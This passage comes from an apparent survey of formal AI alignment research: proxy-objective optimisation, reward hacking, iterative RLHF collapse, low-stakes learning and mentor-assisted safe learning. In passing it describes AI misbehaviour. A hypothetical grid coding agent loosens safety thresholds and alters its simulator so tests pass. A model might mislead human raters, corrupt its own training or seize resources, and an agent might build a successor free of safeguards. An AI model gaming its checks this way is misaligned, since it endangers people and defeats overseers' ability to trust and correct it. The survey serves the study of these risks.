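| 7 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The highest utility possible under this limit is 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The system continues past that point because its proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, is only 10 there and can still rise to 14.1. At that maximum, diversity and well-being have fallen to zero and the designers are worse off than when they started.

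### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value (Theorem 1). Any amount above that would take up resources the robot could use to raise the proxy further.

Theorem 2 concerns how much this hurts the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly" if driving the proxy to its limit always brings the person's utility down to u or below. Suppose that, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact (closed, and bounded in every direction). Then for any level u, any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes and omits at least one, and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ is below B. The converse also holds.

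The theorem therefore requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and that at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough. Because it covers every u, some depth of neglect will produce a disaster of any given severity. Ordinary diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, compactness, provided that utility and resource costs add up attribute by attribute and that no attribute ever becomes nearly free (Proposition 1).

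In the feed, no attribute can fall below 0, so the loss stops at 14.1. Without that floor, the loss can be much larger. Suppose each attribute s contributes 1 − e⁻ˢ to utility, so each further gain adds less and each further loss takes away more. The four attributes must sum to at most 0, and each can fall without limit. The robot starts from (0, 0, 0, 0), where utility is 0, and shifts resources from the two neglected attributes to the two named ones. Utility is −2.2 after each attribute has changed by one unit, −36 after three units and −293 after five, although the proxy rises throughout.

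Someone applying the theorem has to judge which of these cases is closer to their own. The length of a hospital consultation can't fall below zero, but the harm to patients from empty consultations can grow much larger.

### Protecting what the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next change the robot so that it keeps every attribute the proxy leaves out at its starting value. The person's proxy is their own utility function with those starting values filled in. The proxy therefore equals the person's utility in every state the robot can reach, so the robot can't raise one without raising the other (Proposition 2).

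This remedy prevents the loss but may also prevent any gain. In the feed, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resource. Revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining 2 units allow, so utility stays at 16. If the feed had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with 48 units unused, the system could have moved to (5, 5, 5, 5) and raised utility from 12 to 20.

The frozen attributes in the model correspond to a floor, but they cover far more than boundaries do, including everything the person values and hasn't mentioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody can list. Some researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising changes to the world as a whole.

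A floor made of boundaries protects only part of that set. Suppose it holds well-being at 7 but does not protect diversity. The system then ends at about (5.05, 5.05, 0, 7), with a utility of 17.1. In this example, the incomplete floor is better than no floor, which leads to a utility of 14.1. But the system still ends below the 19.4 it passes through on the way, because pursuing the positive goal drives diversity down to 0.

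### Changing the goal along the way

In the interactive version of the model, the person checks on the robot at intervals of length δ. They see everything it has done so far, then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

To choose a proxy, the person needs to know how much each attribute currently matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility gained by spending one more unit of resource on it. In the feed, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right two attributes. The proxy became wrong only after all four attributes had reached 5, when diversity and well-being began to matter more.

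Theorem 3 covers the case where a person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and fills in current values for the rest. It assumes the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers unnamed attributes only as far as it must to raise the named ones. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, every increase in the proxy then also increases utility. The person can guide the robot in short steps, choosing a new proxy before it leaves each neighbourhood.

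Proposition 4 gives the size of a safe step. If the robot changes the world at a rate below ε and people check it at intervals of δ, it moves at most ε × δ between checks, and the person is sure to gain as long as that distance keeps it inside the neighbourhood. The guarantee therefore depends on the product of speed and delay, as did the hospital agent's wrong bookings. If the robot works twice as fast, people have to check twice as often to keep the same guarantee.

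Suppose one designer checks the feed each time revenue and engagement have risen by one unit, and another checks after every three. The first designer stops when all four attributes are at 5 and utility is 20, because she sees that none deserves priority. If she noticed only falls in total utility, she would stop one check later, at 19.5. The second designer checks when revenue and engagement are at 4 and utility is 19.7. Those two attributes are still the scarcer ones, so he lets the system continue. By his next check, utility has fallen to 16 and the whole gain is lost.

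If he keeps to the rule of naming the most sensitive attributes, he will now name diversity and well-being, and the feed will go back through the same states. He will find 19.7 at his next look and 16 at the one after. He can repeat this indefinitely, passing through the best state every time without stopping there. He can always reverse the feed, but some real mistakes are permanent, and a late look then does much more harm.

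### Small tasks with everything else held still

Revision alone can also get stuck. For example, a feed at (1, 1, 1, 9.85) has a utility of 12.8. Moving resources from well-being to the other three attributes would raise utility, but those three are tied for lowest and the designers can name only two. An efficient system might raise these two by cutting the third to 0, which would lower utility to 12.3. Theorem 3 gives no guarantee for such ties.

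Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine their two remedies. At each look, the person names the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades these against each other while holding all unmentioned attributes constant. The first trade moves the state from (1, 1, 1, 9.85) to (7, 1, 1, 7), with a utility of 16. The second leads to (5, 5, 1, 7), with a utility of 18, and the third to (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20. They prove that this procedure always converges to the best feasible state (Proposition 5).

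This model is the closest formal counterpart to a floor plus task-by-task goals. Each task is small and concerns two named things, and the person chooses it after seeing the result of the previous one. The model also counts against the critics' strongest claim, because people in it add positive goals to a floor and reach the best outcome without ever giving the AI a complete account of their values. The critics can point out that the floor in this model protects every attribute, whereas a floor of boundaries protects a few.

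### What the guarantees assume

The assumption that the robot doesn't waste anything matters a great deal. Without it, a robot could raise a named attribute by 0.001 while destroying 1,000 units of an unmentioned one, and the proxy would still rise. Since this could happen in any interval, however short, the best result the person can guarantee is zero gain, which they get by switching the robot off at once (Proposition 3). A careless robot that breaks things violates the assumption as much as a malicious one does.

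Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot not hinder the person's attempts to change the proxy. Their robot pursues its current proxy without anticipating the next one, and it stops when the person sends the "off" signal. The model therefore leaves out the question of whether an agent would let itself be corrected, and Proposition 5 is not evidence either way.

The person in the model sees the entire state at every look and knows which attribute matters most. This doesn't fit the feed example, where the designers omitted well-being because they couldn't measure it. If they still can't measure it, they won't see it fall from 5.8 to 1, and when they look again they will see only that revenue is up. Revision works well for things that people forgot to mention, or found tedious to write down, and will recognise when they see them go wrong. It helps much less with things that people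 can't observe.

The model also has only one person, with one utility function, so it can't be used to decide which of two wards should get the nurses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human judgement and the combining of several people's preferences to future work.

### Goals that mention everything and still go wrong

A designer might hope to escape Theorem 2 by including every attribute in the proxy, if only roughly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too narrow a range of proxies. Some proxies respond to everything people value, but in a simplified way.

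In their simplest model, Cross and colleagues suppose that people rate every state of the world between 0 and 1, and that training guarantees the agent's ratings differ from people's in at most a fraction β of states. They call the agent's ratings catastrophic if optimising them hard enough always drives human value to its lowest level. If people rate no state a 1, catastrophic ratings can satisfy the training guarantee if β allows even one error.

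One example is a railway junction with two switches, and so four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. An agent can match the first three ratings exactly and still rate the crash 1. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so an agent trained to rate 99.9999% of them correctly could still make one such error.

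This result shows what errors training could let through, but it doesn't give the probability that the one error will fall on the crash. Most errors would not rank a terrible state above every good one. However, an agent that searches all the settings will find such an error if there is one, so Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an agent optimises.

They also find that errors become less dangerous when many states are perfect. If there are 1,000 states and people rate 100 of them as perfect (with at least three different ratings in all), an agent must misjudge at least 101 to be catastrophic, because it has to undervalue every perfect state and overrate one of the worst. This gives some support to assigning bounded tasks. Many different schedules would fully satisfy a request for forty appointments, so the agent can misjudge quite a few of them without harm. In Zhuang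 and Hadfield-Menell's model, where more is always better, no outcome fully satisfies the goal.

Small errors in weighting can matter too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only occasionally, through a state useful purely as a means. If the goal is worth 100 and each visit commits the agent to 1,000 uneventful steps, pursuing it earns an average of about 0.1 a step. Suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 a step, which looks small beside 100. The agent then does best by staying in that state for ever.

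### The information in a safe goal

Marklund and colleagues consider how much a designer must communicate to avoid such errors. In their model, an outcome is everything that results from an agent's behaviour. For a coding agent, this is the full record of requests, data and test logs. The true reward r* scores each outcome between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* down, so they supply a proxy reward instead. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward.

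They call objectives that score only outcomes, such as "cut waiting times", "consequentialist". Their results don't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people or prohibiting certain acts. Dalrymple's scores for whole histories count as scores of outcomes under this definition, although his system would stop at a set probability of success instead of maximising.

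Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average result from an agent that knows nothing about the world or about r*. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is what a highly capable agent achieves with the best goal that contains no information about r*. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume this outcome is much worse than lying on the floor, and place the threshold for catastrophe, V†, between the two values.

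Their Theorem 1 gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about r* if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D

Here D = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)), and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D grows as b approaches zero, that is, as the outcomes of pursuing an arbitrary goal become more uniformly worthless. It roughly measures how hard it is to find an acceptable outcome among them.

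The other factor depends on p, the highest attainability of any single outcome. An outcome's attainability is the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, given that the designer doesn't yet know what the world will allow. If p is small, naming one good outcome is no use because the agent probably can't reach it, so the designer needs to list about 1/p alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups, and the designer has to write the goal before learning which one group the agent can reach. The agent will choose the outcome the goal ranks highest in that group, so the top-ranked outcome in each group needs a good chance of being acceptable. This takes at least D bits per group on average, and since the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't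 help with another.

### How large the bound is

The formula alone doesn't make safe goals impractical. For a threshold of 0.5, b of 0.01 and p of one in a million, D is 2.33 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. If p is one in ten, the bound is only 23 bits. Changing b has less effect because D depends on its logarithm. With p at one in a million, lowering b from 0.01 to one in a million raises D to about 9 bits and the bound to about 9 million bits.

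Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for a coding agent that runs software for a business. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions. The designer would then have to supply millions or billions of terabytes. Ten trillion words of text is about 60 terabytes, which would be many times the bound in the mild case but far below the bound for the coding agent.

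At a p of one in a million and one terabyte per outcome, the requirement is more than a trillion times that of the mild case, and the whole difference comes from D. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if b is about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Such a small b makes sense if an outcome is a terabyte-long record, since almost all possible records are gibberish. It is much less obvious if the designer and the agent can describe outcomes in broader terms, such as whether the electricity stays on.

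The theorem, however, assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learned one blackout was bad would know nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version (Theorem 2), in which outcomes fall into known groups and the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group.

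They argue that grouping probably wouldn't help the coding agent much, but this depends heavily on their assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all within reach or all out of reach. If instead each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach, and a group contains ten million outcomes, the chance that at least one is within reach is 99.995%. The bound then falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. Real tasks presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and a designer can't use the theorem to find out where. If Dalrymple is right about language models, they may already group outcomes in much the way people do.

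Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company whose coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. The agent's goal is based on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The result may be a catastrophic blackout. They note that a designer can usually patch any one such failure once it is identified, but that the number of possible failures makes this difficult. In this example, a patch could prevent the blackout only if people discovered the loosened thresholds in time.

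### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

People can also get by with a poor goal if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues model this by penalising the agent for departing from the best uninformed behaviour, with a parameter λ for optimisation pressure. They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value (Theorem 3). The result requires that some of the equally good uninformed courses of action turn out better than others. The proof shows only that value begins to rise as the pressure increases from zero, so the gain may be tiny, and a designer would still have to find the right level.

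Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a bound that is closer to practice. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving, and require only that the proxy correlate with true reward in the situations that policy produces. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive in ordinary ways. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

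With a correlation of r, and both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how far the agent's situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and nobody can be sure that things have improved.

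Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy favoured saving money on insulin, the base policy scored −72.6 on patients' health (in thousands, where higher is better). Unrestricted optimisation lowered this to −599. An agent held close to the base policy scored −47.6, not far from the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, the best restricted agent scored −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the base policy and −2.7 for an agent trained on the true reward. Staying close to familiar behaviour prevented disaster in both simulations, but in the pandemic simulation it also prevented most of the possible improvement. These figures are for the best strength of restriction, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true reward. A hospital would not know it, although their method did work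 over a range of strengths.

### Revising a goal as the agent learns

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems for a goal that the designer states once, before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that the designer could do better by continually updating the goal. The designer can give feedback while watching the agent act, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would avert catastrophe, and nobody appears to have extended their bound to cover it since March 2026.

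Their simple case suggests how much revision could save. If the designer finds out which of the million groups is within reach before stating the goal, information about that group alone may be enough, which would take a few bits instead of 2.3 million. This requires a designer who can find out what is within reach. A very capable agent may know this when the people instructing it don't, and they would then depend on its reports. There is also no such saving for a standing rule that people write before they know which situations will arise.

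In very small environments, a few bits of feedback are sometimes enough for an agent to learn safety rules. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes language-model agents that work out such rules from one-bit danger warnings in simple grid environments. In one environment, which tests how an agent behaves when its supervisor is absent, the agents learned to treat a high visible reward as a trap. They scored 41 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted, against 17 for agents without this kind of learning. Such environments contain a handful of hazards, and someone has to recognise each one to send the warning.

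People don't need to write a new goal at every revision either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that keeps the flawed proxy and adds a correction based on people's comparisons of pairs of the agent's attempts at a task. Where the proxy already ranks a pair as people do, the method is designed to leave the proxy's scores unchanged. Where the rankings differ, it favors lowering the score of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one. People still have to be able to tell which attempt was worse.

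Repeated revision can go wrong when the AI influences its own future goal, a possibility that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well with it. Developers often repeat this process, retraining the reward model on comparisons of the newest answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the language model then affects the goal it will be trained on next, because its answers determine what the reward model learns from.

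They call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The language model produces more of the answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the error. In their small-scale tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Checking more often doesn't fix such a reward model, just as it doesn't help a designer who can't measure well-being.

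Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to standard training, which treats the current reward model as permanent. They calculate how a language model would behave if its training also accounted for how its answers will change the next reward model, and find that it would avoid answers that the current one overrates. They add a training penalty that approximates this effect. With the penalty, Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, gave better answers than under standard repeated RLHF.

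Their proposal runs against a worry from contract theory that an agent which foresees a change to its reward has reason to obstruct it. In their analysis foresight helps, because a far-sighted model gains nothing by relying on overrated answers that retraining on accurate feedback will expose. Their controlled simulations score answers by the true utility, but if a model could mislead the people who compare its answers, the same foresight would give it a reason to do so.

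## Models of mistakes that cannot be undone

Designers who check a feed too late can still restore it, but a hospital can't do the same for a patient who has become too ill for the operation she was waiting for. Whether errors stay small and fixable therefore depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Learning theorists have proved versions of this claim under stated conditions. They measure an AI by its regret, meaning how much worse it does than some better decision-maker would have done.

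### When no single decision costs much

Christiano, who defended narrow value learning, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of an AI's decisions matters very little to people and they care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if the AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because one such decision would matter enormously.

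In Christiano's formal version, the system makes T decisions, and ρ is the largest loss that one bad decision can cause if the system behaves well at every later step. The correction delay is k decisions, meaning that developers can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k. Christiano's target is a total loss of order ρk√T, compared with a system whose goals match people's.

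This total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, falls as T grows. If T = 10,000 and ρ = 1, and we ignore constants, the total loss with k = 1 is 100, or 0.01 per decision. With k = 50 it is 5,000, or 0.5 per decision, which is half the worst possible. At that delay the system would have to make 25 million decisions to bring the average down to 0.01.

Under up-front specification, designers have to foresee the tricky cases. In the low-stakes setting, they can wait for a tricky case to turn up, let the system get it wrong, and train on it. When the mix of cases changes, as it does in a flu season, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, and its errors in the meantime do little harm because each decision has low stakes. Christiano defines the loss at each step by assuming good behaviour afterwards, so the losses add up exactly to the total shortfall.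 Developers can therefore score one decision at a time, and a training method that keeps the sum of those losses small keeps the total shortfall small.

People also don't have to score every decision. If they score a random 5% of the 10,000 and train the system on those, its loss on the 500 scored decisions is about √500, or 22. Because the 500 were chosen at random, its loss on all 10,000 is about 20 times as large, or 450. The average loss per decision is then 0.045 instead of 0.01, but people do only a twentieth of the scoring.

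The delay also causes less loss than Christiano's expression suggests, at least where the basic guarantee holds. If k copies of the system take turns, each copy gets feedback on its last decision before making its next one, and each makes only T/k decisions. The total loss is then about k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT). With k = 50, this is about 707, or 0.07 per decision.

### Small steps in the same direction

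Mathematicians have proved the √T guarantee only for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so a learner that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. The losses of neural networks have far more complicated shapes, but Christiano still expects something similar to hold in practice. He thinks the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find, because a training method that can't find the best network limits every system, whatever its aims. His argument also first assumes that developers know exactly what each decision was worth. Some consequences take years to appear, so he settles for a system that does as well as a well-meaning one as far as people can tell at the time.

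He acknowledges that this leaves room for serious harm. In a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps, every decision is low-stakes, yet things can get steadily worse if nobody understands what the steps are doing. A disaster might need 100 conditions to hold at once, none of them harmful alone, and a reviewer who scores each step on its own merits will approve all 100. To prevent the disaster, she would have to penalise steps that only help make it possible, and she can't do that without knowing what they could lead to.

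A critic of Christiano's wider approach raised a different problem, that small decisions may fail together. Suppose three copies of an agent vote on every booking and each is wrong 1 time in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If all three apply the same faulty definition of "waiting", they get the same bookings wrong, and the majority is still wrong 1 time in 100.

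Christiano considers the hardest case to be a single failure that removes the means of correcting failures, since no later retraining can help. He hopes that an AI can learn to stay well away from anything irreversible without losing much ability, and that developers can train it to do so by looking for its worst behaviour in artificial situations, where a failure harms nobody.

### Adding losses and multiplying risks

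*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that an agent can make up for its mistakes. It defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors as well as larger disasters. An agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

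An agent can score well when its payoffs are added and badly when they are multiplied. If its payoff is 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the sum is 999 out of a possible 1,000. The product is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all 1,000 rounds. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent would need a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per round.

The low-stakes guarantee doesn't help when mistakes can't be undone. An average loss of 0.01 over 10,000 decisions was a good result when the losses were small and people could absorb them. If 0.01 is instead the chance of a catastrophe in each round, the agent's chance of avoiding one in all 10,000 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Most of learning theory aims for average regret that shrinks to zero, but Plaut and colleagues need total regret to shrink to zero.

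### Asking a mentor

An agent can't learn by trial and error which actions are catastrophic. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, it can ask a mentor to show it what they would do in the current situation. The agent never observes its payoffs, which are its chances of avoiding catastrophe, because people in real life see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of them.

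The agent also needs some way to use an answer again. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and m(x) for what the mentor would do in x. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some number L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. If L is 0.01 and two patients are 0.1 apart, giving the second the treatment the mentor chose for the first adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

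Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions an agent asks its mentor about shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 (Theorem 4.1), meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

Their proof uses a simple world in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1 and there are two possible actions. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides the right action for each, so learning the answer in one section doesn't help with any other. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, where the risk is 1 in 20,000. Neighbouring situations therefore always have similar risks, as local generalization requires.

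Now suppose the agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections because it asks no questions there. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. It could have removed the risk by asking one question per section, which is 10,000 questions or 1% of its decisions, but the agent would then fail in another world with finer sections. The sections can't be too fine, because wrong actions in a very narrow section are nearly harmless. The proof works because there is always a suitable width in between.

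That world is hard because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. The positive result (Theorem 5.2) assumes that the mentor follows some rule from a known class, and that the class is learnable in a standard sense. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can sort in every possible way. Rules of the form "refer every patient over a certain age" have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can put any one patient on either side, but no cutoff refers a 60-year-old and leaves out an 80-year-old. This version also assumes that nobody can steer the agent into a narrow set of awkward cases. If an adversary can choose the cases freely, the class has to meet a stricter condition.

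The agent keeps a set of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. Most of the time it acts on one of them. It asks the mentor at random moments to keep learning, and it always asks when the present case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The learning limits how many mistakes it makes, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit how much harm each mistake can do. Together they shrink both the total regret and the share of cases in which it asks to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove the same limit for sums as for products, so an agent that keeps its chance of one disaster low in this way also limits the total of smaller irreversible harms.

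The designer has to base the distance that counts as "too far" on how long the agent will run. An agent that will make a million decisions must be more careful from the start than one that will make a thousand.

This theorem strongly supports the case for task-by-task input. Nobody gives the agent a definition of catastrophe, and the same agent works for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization. It learns what people want to avoid from examples, one case at a time. Critics can reply that the distance measure serves as a standing rule, because the same measure determines which cases the agent brings to a person in every task.

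### Actions that change what comes next

In that model, researchers compare the agent and mentor on the same series of situations, but in many jobs a bad action leads to worse situations later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with no way to tell which is which. No agent can be sure of choosing correctly without help.

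Many earlier guarantees avoided the problem by assuming that an agent can always recover. Others judged an agent only on its actions from its current state, so an agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, would perform perfectly. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each one's own actions determine the states it reaches afterwards.

They prove that the agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question still shrink to zero, without resets and with infinitely many possible situations (Theorem 10). Much of the proof shows that an agent which matches the mentor's safety closely enough ends up in similar situations. If the agent's total regret in the catastrophe model is R, its total loss of reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R. Since R shrinks to zero as T grows, the average loss of reward does too.

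Both quantities can shrink very slowly, falling roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. The shares of questions below ignore constants and logarithms.

| Features (n) | Share of decisions that need a question, after 1 million decisions | Decisions made before the share falls to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
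| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion (10¹²) |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

At 2,000 decisions a day, the hospital agent would need more than a million years to make a trillion. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on constant questioning when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for use. The agent's questions have to cover the whole space of situations because it starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving it a stock of past cases would help considerably, and a hospital has many of these.

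### When nobody answers, or the agent doubts itself

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor. In each case it can follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always scores zero and gives it no information, while acting can gain at most 1 and can lose any amount. They prove that an agent which always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the case, can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that if every case is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would have been good. Their algorithm acts only in cases fairly similar to those its policy is known to handle, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows harm. Its average regret shrinks to zero if the cases all come from one fixed source.

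This depends on inaction being safe, which staying within the floor doesn't ensure. The hospital agent can safely leave next month's roster alone until somebody answers, but not an urgent referral that arrives at midnight.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a reward-maximising agent that does not use a distance measure. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that they could fall as low as −L, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its forecast of future reward drops to −1, it hands control to a mentor. If L is 999, it does this once it sees a 1 in 500 chance of permanent disaster, even if it expects perfect rewards otherwise.

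They prove that the agent turns to its mentors less and less often, and that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. It is also never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short computer program could recognise. People don't have to list these events in advance, or even think of them. However, L has to double for each extra bit of program length, and a larger L makes the agent more timid. Probably no short program could recognise harm to a patient from a badly drawn roster.

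Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly as they define it. It can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids harmless actions that no mentor would have taken. It might also build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor may be unable to stop.

### What the proofs need from people

All the results about mentors measure regret relative to the mentor, so an agent that perfectly copies a reckless mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, but they think high-stakes uses need one who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application altogether if no such mentor exists. Ebtekar and Cohen ask for a little less, because their mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

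The mentor in these models follows one fixed policy. An anaesthetist deciding on sedation for a frail patient comes close to this ideal, but the duty manager who allocates nurses on Saturday night doesn't, because the hospital has several duty managers. If one favours cardiology and another maternity, the agent has no single policy to learn.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers an AI that learns from people's comparisons when those comparisons deviate from what people really want. If the average deviation stays at a fixed level, in the worst case no method can make the average regret shrink to zero. Reviewers who always lean slightly towards neat-looking schedules could have this effect, however many schedules they compare. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a more hopeful result, a regret bound for a learner that chooses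 which expert answers to pay for while still learning how to correct them. An expert who errs consistently therefore remains useful. But a learner can correct an expert's answers only if it sees how things turn out, which is too late when the harm is irreversible. Experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers are right about an AI's work.

The models of Plaut and colleagues also require a mentor who always answers immediately. Timing matters a great deal when actions are irreversible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that asking can help most before the agent commits to an action. Waiting may show whether the agent really needs help, but in the meantime it may do something that rules out the good options.

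Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that rely on one person for answers. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records, ask, or work on other parts of its task. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second has 17% if the first fails, and the third has 10% if both fail, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works.

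They also prove that ranking each agent's question on its own cannot find the best order, because the right order depends on everything else in the queue. Their method compares pairs of tasks by how much each delays the other. On 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. The proof supports the critics on one point, because the best rule for ordering questions covers all the tasks and can't be supplied with any single one. The simulations also support the proponents, because a fairly simple rule of that kind does almost as well as a perfect one. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that no disaster can happen, and it counts only delay and interruption as costs.

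Finally, the answers have to carry over to similar cases, and the agent has to recognise when they don't. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a similarity measure based only on size will wrongly treat them as alike, while a better one would place them far apart. Their agent needs only to measure how far a new case is from the nearest earlier one, but it must do so perfectly, and detecting unfamiliar cases reliably is an open problem.

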